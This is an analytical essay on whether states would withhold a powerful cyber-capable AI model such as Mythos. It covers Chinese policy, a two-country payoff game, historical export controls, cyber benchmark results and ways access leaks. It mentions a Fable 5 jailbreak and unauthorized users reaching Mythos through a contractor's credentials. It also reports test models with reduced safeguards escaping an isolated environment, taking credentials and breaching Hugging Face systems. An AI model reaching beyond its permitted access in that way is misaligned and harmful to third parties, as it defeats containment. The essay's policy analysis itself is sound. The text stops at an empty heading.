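Chinese officials seem to see a model like Mythos as a weapon. The Next Web, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that they worry about someone using it against China, and resent that Anthropic denies the country access even for ordinary purposes. Officials who fear American control of the model would presumably also worry about others getting a Chinese equivalent.

But releasing a Chinese equivalent would not arm China's main rival, which already has Mythos. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, also doubts that a stronger model alone would make an attacker dangerous. Anthropic got its alarming results by giving Mythos to a skilled security team with a lot of computing power. An attacker who downloaded a Chinese model would need similar resources and a reason to attack China. Webster adds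 that China already felt very vulnerable to foreign spying and sabotage, so it is hard to say which new ability would alarm its leaders enough to act.

Commey offers a way to calculate whom a release helps. A release adds to a group's abilities only if the group would not have found a substitute anyway. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt), and the release gives it that fraction of the model's usefulness. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, so they take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. After one year, the release has given them 39% of the model's usefulness. A government that already has its own version gains nothing, while a petty criminal with no other way to get one gains nearly all of the model's usefulness. A country that catches up with the leader therefore has less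 to fear from a release helping its main rival than the leader did, but as much to fear from it helping criminals.

As for command, the US government showed in June that it could get a model switched off within hours. Webster thinks the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that Beijing could control such a model by adding little to its existing compliance system.

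But officials have to use this power in time. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, imagines a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights hours after announcing it. A few days later, security specialists discover that the model is as good as Mythos at finding unknown flaws, but by then it is too late to recall it. One of the newsletter's writers observed that the Chinese government did not seem to monitor new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

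A state can also command its developers and still lose control of the technology. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, points out that American officials assume that the laboratories will comply, that the technology will not leak and that nobody will copy it. It calls these "fairly stringent assumptions".

### Why leaders and followers gain different things

A leader is a country whose model has no equivalent elsewhere, so withholding the model can prevent harm until an equivalent appears. A long lead may also be valuable in itself. Anthropic wrote in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would be "enormously advantageous". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but many officials would agree.

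But a leader doesn't have to stop selling. In the same paper, Anthropic described success as democracies leading in adoption and worldwide distribution as well as in model intelligence. It wanted the government to protect the lead by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, which would let American companies keep their foreign customers.

Selling access can also give a state power. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman into countries at the centre of financial and internet networks. Such a country can cut others off, and it can also watch what passes through the network. A government whose companies host a model for the whole world has both options. If it cuts off its rivals, it can no longer learn from their use of the model and it gives them a reason to build their own, so an intelligence agency might well prefer to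 keep them as customers.

A follower is in a different position, because equivalents of its model already exist abroad. If foreign companies are selling them, a dangerous user whom the follower refuses can go elsewhere the same day. The lead time is then zero, so every term in the earlier rule that depends on the number of months is also zero. Withholding brings the country only a loss, F, the one-time loss from customers and allies turning away.

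Chinese developers have released their models openly instead of withholding them, and they have gained from it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness the "secret sauce" of a fast follower and says that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing weights but won trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Webster adds that the attention helps start-ups find investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve all their users while training new models, so they would struggle to earn much more by keeping the weights private and selling hosted access.

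Giving a model away is also less of a sacrifice if it was cheap to make. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, cites DeepSeek's statement that its R1 model cost $294,000 to train on 512 chips. This figure covers only the last stage of training, and DeepSeek had said the underlying model cost nearly $6 million. The total is still far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that American laboratories reportedly spend.

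A follower may still decide to withhold a model when it catches up with one that the leader is keeping to itself, such as Mythos 5. If the United States sells Mythos 5 to nobody abroad, a Chinese company that matched it would be the first able to offer such a model to the rest of the world. Dangerous users would have no other supplier, so Chinese officials would face a real choice about whether to withhold it.

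Four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do with such a model. On average, they gave a 45% chance of a limited release, first to ministries and trusted companies and later to the public. They gave about a 33% chance of an ordinary release with little interference, and about a 23% chance that the state would keep the model secret. All four thought some kind of withholding was more likely than not, though one put it at only 55%.

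Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter, gave the highest figure, 80%. He argued that many parts of the Chinese state benefit a little from open models, while the harm falls on the security apparatus, which does not want to share its hacking abilities. He also noted that the leading start-ups have no other product, such as chips, that would sell better if models were free. Irene Zhang, another of the writers, thought a secret model was the most likely outcome and recalled that China had kept its nuclear and missile programmes highly classified. These are informed guesses rather than evidence, and in most of them "the same" means an early period of restricted access, which is closer to Project Glasswing than to the June order.

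### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, have equally capable models, and each can either withhold its model or sell access. The following payoffs are invented, but they follow from the starting values in the earlier rule, where withholding prevents a net 3 units of harm a month and causes a one-time loss of 12 units.

Assume that if both countries withhold, nobody else can supply an equivalent for a year. Each country then gains 12 × 3 − 12 = 24. If A withholds alone, dangerous users go to B, so A's lead time is zero and it loses 12, while B gains S from selling to the customers A turned away. If neither withholds, both get 0. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

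| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 24, 24 | −12, S |
| **A sells** | S, −12 | 0, 0 |

With S = 10, A does best to copy B. If B withholds, A gets 24 by withholding and only 10 by selling. If B sells, A loses 12 by withholding and loses nothing by selling. Each country therefore withholds only if it expects the other to. Let q be the probability that B withholds. A does better by withholding if

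24q − 12(1 − q) > S·q

which means that q must be greater than 12/(36 − S). With S = 10, A has to think there is at least a 46% chance that B will withhold. With S = 20, it has to be at least 75% sure.

With S = 30, A does better to sell whatever B does. It gets 30 instead of 24 if B withholds, and 0 instead of −12 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 0, although each would have got 24 if both had withheld. If selling to the other country's customers were worth less than 24, each country would do better to withhold as long as the other did.

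With S = 10, the claim that any country would do the same is therefore true in the literal sense that each country copies the other, but both might sell. With S = 30, the claim is false if it means that any country would withhold, because if one country did, the other would take its customers.

Game theorists call the first case a trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the same disagreement over the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Some researchers treat that race as a prisoner's dilemma. Others think racing is so dangerous that each country would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

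Supporters of the argument usually mean something stronger, that a country will withhold its model regardless of what others do. In the example, this is true only if A leads B by more than the four-month break-even point found earlier. With that lead, A gains by withholding even if it knows that B will sell as soon as it can.

The order of moves also matters. If S is 10 and B sees A withhold before deciding, B will withhold too, since it gets 24 by withholding and 10 by selling. A doesn't need to trust B in that case, but it does need to know how much B values the sales. If A thinks S is 10 when S is really 30, A withholds, B sells, and A loses 12.

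The example leaves out the possibility that a country will use its withheld model to attack others. In two of ChinaTalk's scenarios, Chinese intelligence uses its exclusive access to break into foreign systems. If A expects B to do this, joint withholding is worth less than 24 to A, and A may prefer to sell its model to B's likely victims so that they can defend themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state with a decisive advantage in AI might convince a rival that it will not exploit that advantage. The state might arrange things so that breaking its word would harm it, or accept a loss in advance that only a restrained state would accept. Merely announcing that a model is too dangerous to share does neither, and the rival may conclude that the state is keeping a weapon for itself.

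### What states have done before

Governments have withheld other powerful technologies, and not only from their enemies.

| State and technology | What it withheld | From whom | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear weapons | Information on how to make them | All other countries, including Britain | From 1946; until 1958 for Britain |
| Soviet Union, nuclear weapons | A sample bomb and technical data | China, its ally | From 1959, permanently |
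| Britain, public-key cryptography | The method | Everyone outside a few intelligence agencies | From the early 1970s until 1997 |
| United States, encryption | Products with strong encryption | Most foreign customers | From the 1970s until about 2000 |
| United States, satellite navigation | The accurate GPS signal | All civilians, including Americans | 1990 to 2000 |
| United States, F-22 fighter | The aircraft | All foreign buyers | Since 1997 |

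British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but Congress cut Britain off anyway with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Economist editorial in The Straits Times concludes from this and similar cases that control depends on whether rivals can develop a technology themselves, and points out that cooperation resumed after Britain had done so. The dates only loosely support this. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and hoped this would restore the partnership, but it did not. The two countries signed a full agreement in July 1958, eight months after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb and nine months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States may have signed as much because it wanted a stronger ally as because it respected British science.

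The Soviet Union did the same to China. In 1957 it promised China a sample bomb and the data to build more. In June 1959 it postponed the delivery, citing its nuclear test-ban talks with the United States and Britain, and the delivery never happened. It withdrew its experts the following year, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964. This is good evidence that a very different political system can make the same choice, even against an ally. But the Soviet Union had already helped the Chinese programme for several years, so it did not always regard a Chinese bomb as an unacceptable threat.

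Britain's secrecy about public-key cryptography is a stranger case. The technique lets two people who have never met send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, worked out the idea in 1970 and a practical method in 1973. American academics published equivalents in 1976 and 1977, and much of the internet's security came to depend on them. GCHQ kept its own discovery secret until 1997. For the last twenty years of that secrecy, everyone else already had the method, so the premise about gain cannot explain GCHQ's silence. A state may go on withholding a discovery long after it has stopped benefiting, as GCHQ did because secrecy was its habit and it had no customers to lose.

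The American encryption controls are a closer match for the June order because they affected private companies with customers abroad. Netscape sold its early web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to foreigners. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days using spare time on ordinary computers. Meanwhile, anyone could download PGP, a strong encryption program written by an American, Phil Zimmermann. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that other governments, including Britain's, also tried to restrict encryption. It says the American controls collapsed because strong encryption was freely available around the world and the controls were hurting American companies without improving security.

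Solicitors Journal describes two differences between frontier models and encryption. A provider can cut off access to a hosted model, and running a stolen one usually requires a data centre. Both differences help a government keep a model from ordinary criminals for longer than it could keep encryption from them, but they help less against foreign states, which have data centres.

The GPS case is the best evidence of what other countries do once they have the technology too. The United States added errors to the civilian signal, so that receivers could be wrong by as much as 100 metres, while its armed forces used an accurate signal. During the Gulf War it had to remove the errors for some months because its own troops were using civilian receivers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even after 2000, when the United States stopped degrading the signal, the possibility that it would deny the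 service led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. National prestige and hopes for domestic industry probably also played a part.

All three rival systems offer civilians a free signal and reserve their most sensitive service for the armed forces or other authorised users. None of their owners copied the American practice of deliberately degrading the civilian signal worldwide, partly because a country that did so would have lost users to GPS.

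The United States treats fighter aircraft in a similar way. Japan wanted the F-22 but ended up buying the F-35, which America sells to its allies. In its editorial, The Straits Times expects a similar hierarchy for AI, in which America would guard the best capabilities, allies might get the next best, and everyone else could buy a "sufficiently handicapped" model. Congress has banned F-22 exports for 29 years, but an aircraft is much harder to copy than software, and the manufacturer always had the US Air Force as a customer.

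These cases support the prediction best when the state owned the technology or was its main buyer. The bomb, GPS and GCHQ's mathematics had few or no foreign customers, so S was close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI have large foreign sales, so a government that withholds their models gives up much more.

The list is also biased, because people looking for examples of withholding remember the states that withheld. In 1946 Britain led the world in jet engines, and its government approved Rolls-Royce's sale of several dozen to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which fought American and British forces in Korea a few years later. The British government could have blocked the sale, so it isn't true that any country would withhold a decisive capability from a rival, though many have.

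States have also agreed to withhold together, as in the example where both countries get 24. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nuclear powers promised not to help other countries get the bomb. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke those limits by supplying equipment that could make quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. The two companies profited from the kind of sales that other members had given up. Even among allies, the gain from selling can be large enough for a company to break an agreement.

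### Prediction and justification

Someone who says that any country would do the same may be making a prediction or offering a justification. The prediction is useful to foreign customers. If it is right, a Danish hospital that switches from a hosted American model to a hosted Chinese one still risks being cut off. Someone offering the justification is telling critics that they have no right to complain about something they would do themselves.

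Even if any country would do the same, that does not justify the June order. Most governments would probably spy on their allies if they could do it safely, but that does not make it right. To justify the order, its supporters have to show that it prevented more harm than it caused, and they cannot do that by pointing to what China would have done.

The prediction can still affect whether withholding makes sense. With S = 10, a country has good reason to withhold if it expects its rival to withhold, but not if it expects its rival to sell. American officials who say that China would do the same are therefore relying on China to keep dangerous users away from its models.

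A state's motives also matter more to whether withholding a model is justified than to whether other states would do the same. Business Standard asks whether economic nationalism or a real fear for national security motivates the new restrictions in the United States and China, and notes that most past trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were protectionist. Either motive would lead a state to withhold a model, but only the fear for security could justify depriving a foreign hospital of a tool it uses to protect its patients' records. Business Standard thinks China's concerns may be genuine, because Beijing has used cheap models to extend its economic power and would lose some of that power by restricting them.

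An American who accepts national security as a reason to withhold a model also has to accept it from Beijing. In October 2026 China proposed export licences for its strongest models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry's aim of ensuring "the safety and controllability" of the technology. The ministry also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and defence industries. American officials gave much the same reasons in June.

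The ministry also said it had consulted international practice, according to ChinaTalk. One of its proposed thresholds, 10^26 operations of training computation, is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced.

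## How large the capability gap is and how long it lasts

The benefit of withholding a model depends on how far ahead it is and how soon somebody else matches it. Critics of the June order often called the gap overstated, but they meant different things. Some argued that models already on sale could do what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Others argued that Chinese models were close behind American ones, or that high test scores would not lead to much real damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others.

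### Withheld models and models on sale

Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Critics often cited a finding from the same announcement, that GPT-5.5 and other models matched the jailbroken Fable 5. That comparison covered a single jailbreak, so it does not show that those models match Mythos 5.

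Mythos Preview's lead is much clearer in writing exploits for flaws than in finding them. The research institute Epoch AI makes this distinction in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well AI models develop exploits. It gives a model descriptions of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets with each. The scale runs from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution with 16 to 18 of the 41, and GPT-5.5 with one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post by a security tester. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the Carnegie Mellon team checked the transcripts and verified the results.

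Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models appeared in the same month, so Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months of normal progress.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look closer in simulations of whole attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks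 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon finished in two of ten, and that it scored slightly higher on the institute's expert-level individual tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model, in three of ten. Epoch AI points out that some people who called the two models equal were using results from the earlier version. But with only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a difference this large on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time, even if both models had the same chance of finishing it. The difference on ExploitBench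 is far too large to be explained by luck.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also gave Project Glasswing's members large usage credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running it.

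Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, give this doubt some support. Several AI tools had searched curl's code before Mythos Preview did. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The forum post also cites XBOW, a security company that had access to Mythos and called it a "major advance" at spotting possible flaws in source code. XBOW still thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses.

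### Tests that gave small models the code

Sceptics most often cited a test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* draws a similar conclusion from trials with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

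Giving a model the right passage of code removes much of the work. A model that searches a whole operating system, which can have hundreds of thousands of files, has to decide which parts to read, follow data from one part to another, and reject code that looks dangerous but isn't. AISLE also put hints in its prompts. For the OpenBSD flaw, it told the models to consider what certain comparisons do when a number grows so large that it wraps around, which is how the flaw arises.

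False alarms make a full search harder still. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always spots the real flaw but wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions will report about 1,001 flaws, which someone has to check to find the real one. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time.

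Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, ran a test that was closer to a real search. It gave models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. The forum post reports that none found either flaw, and that they mostly failed even when the testers pointed to the right function. This is hard to reconcile with AISLE's result for FreeBSD, so the prompts and tools used with a model evidently affect the results a great deal.

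That is close to Fort's own conclusion. He accepts that his test doesn't show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search for them, and that defenders can afford to run cheap models over everything. His argument is plausible for finding flaws, but less so for exploiting them. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the opening had room for only about 304, so Mythos split them across 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution, though some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test.

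Epoch AI notes that skill at writing exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that people waste less time checking false reports.

### How soon American competitors caught up

When Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, it expected similar models to become widely available, and OpenAI had one within months.

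OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about 12 weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. If the figures are comparable, OpenAI had roughly matched Mythos Preview by the summer and passed Mythos 5 by September.

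OpenAI sells Astra with stronger safeguards than before, so the public did not simply receive in September what the government had withheld in June. Still, the timing suggests that when a government withholds one company's model, it can expect a domestic competitor to match that model within about three months. The US government can ask the competitor to wait too, as it did with GPT-5.6. It can't do that with a Chinese developer, so how much lead time the US gains by restricting its whole industry depends mainly on how far behind China is.

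### The test of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It places Kimi K3 well behind the best American models on cyber capabilities but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in these tests. The table combines its results with the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

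| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best models |

The results are preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a few of their evaluations, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary customer would get less help from the American models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and a commercially available American model may therefore be smaller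 than the gap in scores.

One success in ten may also be enough if the attacker can easily try again. An attacker with a 10% chance each time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the victim.

Irregular separately tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench scenario, a few months after the first closed models did. The model solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber, a harder set that uses real software and hardware.

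### Measuring the lag in months

Testers express the gap in time by finding an older American model that performs about as well as the Chinese one and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses this method and puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

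*China is falling behind in the AI race*, from The Decoder, reports that CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek's model. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a later estimate by Epoch AI for GLM-5.3.

| Tester and tests | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, individual cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
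| UK AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| UK AISI, individual cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, five fields including cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is five months behind by one estimate and eight by another, and the size of the gap depends on which tests are used. CAISI tested mathematics, science and abstract reasoning as well as cyber. Even within cyber, DeepSeek did worse on UK AISI's simulated attacks than on individual tasks. In the simulated attacks it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model even when it came out.

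The testers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber ability is narrowing, while CAISI reported that the gap across its five fields is widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Ahmed, writing in late November, thinks the lag could reach nine months.

Some claims that China has nearly caught up use a different measure. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. But when models score near the top of a test, the last few points can take many months to gain. On ExploitBench, a hard test, the gap in July was 44 percentage points.

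NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. It also quotes a technology executive who expects the gap to disappear soon because it has shrunk from ten months to four. Two measurements are weak evidence for that forecast. A model can also be excellent at ordinary programming and still write poor exploits, as Kimi K3 did.

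Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep saying China has caught up because they mistake its resources for results. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips its developers lack. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

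UK AISI matched the Chinese models with American ones released before Mythos Preview, and warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will make a jump like Mythos Preview's. Epoch AI's trend allows a rough guess. If Chinese models stay four to seven months behind the trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, a Chinese equivalent would appear 11 to 14 months after April 2026, or between March and June 2027. The guess could easily be wrong by several months, because Epoch AI's figure is very uncertain and Chinese developers may improve faster or slower than the trend. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects other countries to have such models "within a year or two", according to the forum post.

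### The rule on overseas data centres

The BIS rule of 19 November may lengthen the lag because it covers foreign data centres where some Chinese developers rent computing power to train their models. In guidance of 1 December, BIS told some operators already providing such services to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to the American broadcaster VOA. BIS will decide case by case, so the effect depends on how many applications it approves.

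VOA relays a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was behind schedule. Zhipu had planned to release it in November, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Reuters published the report only a week after the rule took effect, so the rule probably didn't cause the initial delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to computing power abroad.

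Less frequent releases lengthen the lag even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last. If a developer releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. If it releases one a year, the average age is six months. The change Moonshot's insider described would therefore add at least three months to the company's average lag.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. American efforts to stop distillation affect smaller updates sooner. The rule will affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips.

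Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo says 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States may have gained a longer lead for a year or two but lost some of its power to slow China later.

### From test scores to real damage

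UK AISI's simulated networks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no active defenders or security monitoring software, and a model isn't penalized for triggering alarms. The designers also deliberately included a path through the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

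Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. UK AISI limits each attempt at an individual task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but a determined attacker could use far more. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, so the institute can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached more reassuring conclusions in March 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best public models had gone in 18 months from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, but none finished it. They did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and their attacks were fairly easy to detect.

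The finding that no model could finish such an attack was soon out of date. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and by August four publicly released closed models had too. The finding about noise may last longer. Irregular tests evasion separately from breaking in, and Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that OpenAI's models barely improved at hiding during the few months in which they became much better at attacking.

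Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come closer to real conditions because they use current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a modern phone. In the browser test, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, and a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

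OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) goes further and rates Astra "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular agrees that attackers could do real harm with Astra, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. Both accounts can be true if most well-protected systems are not fully hardened.

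The best evidence that these abilities work outside a test comes from an accident. In July, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had gone rogue and blame the people who failed to isolate them, but the breach is evidence of the models' abilities whoever was at fault.

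Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 has been on sale since the spring without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence that attackers don't immediately use a strong public model to cause a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos, because GPT-5.5 rarely managed the most serious kind of exploit.

### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI companies use warnings to attract investment. The companies need enormous sums to train their models, and calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound more impressive. Woodward and Rogoyski class some announcements about dangerous models as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for frightening customers into buying. Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it found little in curl.

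Anthropic reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output, so outsiders can't tell whether the impressive examples are typical.

Some of the critics have interests of their own. AISLE sells a system that competes with Anthropic's approach, and according to the forum post, Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs Schneier on Security, is apparently an adviser to AISLE. Press coverage went further than AISLE's study. Fort's results do not support the headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the article acknowledges that the study did not dispute the model's overall performance.

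Anthropic had reason to make Mythos sound formidable in April, and to make the Fable 5 jailbreak sound trivial in June, when its product was off the market. UK AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index mostly support the company's April claims about exploits. But its claims about finding flaws may well be inflated, because nobody has published a comparison that gave older models the same budget as Mythos. Anthropic could run that comparison itself and publish the false alarms along with the discoveries.

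## Whether a withheld capability stays withheld

A government that withholds a model hopes hostile users will have to wait until someone else builds an equivalent, but they can instead use another person's account, steal the weights, or train a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. An order that shuts out customers makes only some of these routes harder.

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

Outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord and got in with the credentials of a member who did contract work for Anthropic. They worked out where to find the model partly from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. They reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites,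 and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggests they chose harmless tasks to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the users had got beyond the contractor's environment.

A more serious suspicion emerged in June, when one unnamed person told Semafor that the White House had imposed its export controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, how it got in, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls, which is not a denial that it happened.

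No public confirmation seems to have followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, because Anthropic can only report what it detected and has an interest in the answer. The claim is still unproven, and the case for the June order should not rest on it.

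Someone with a borrowed account can use the model only until the provider notices. Withholding reduces the number of accounts that could leak, but each approved organisation still has to guard its own. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Theft of the weights

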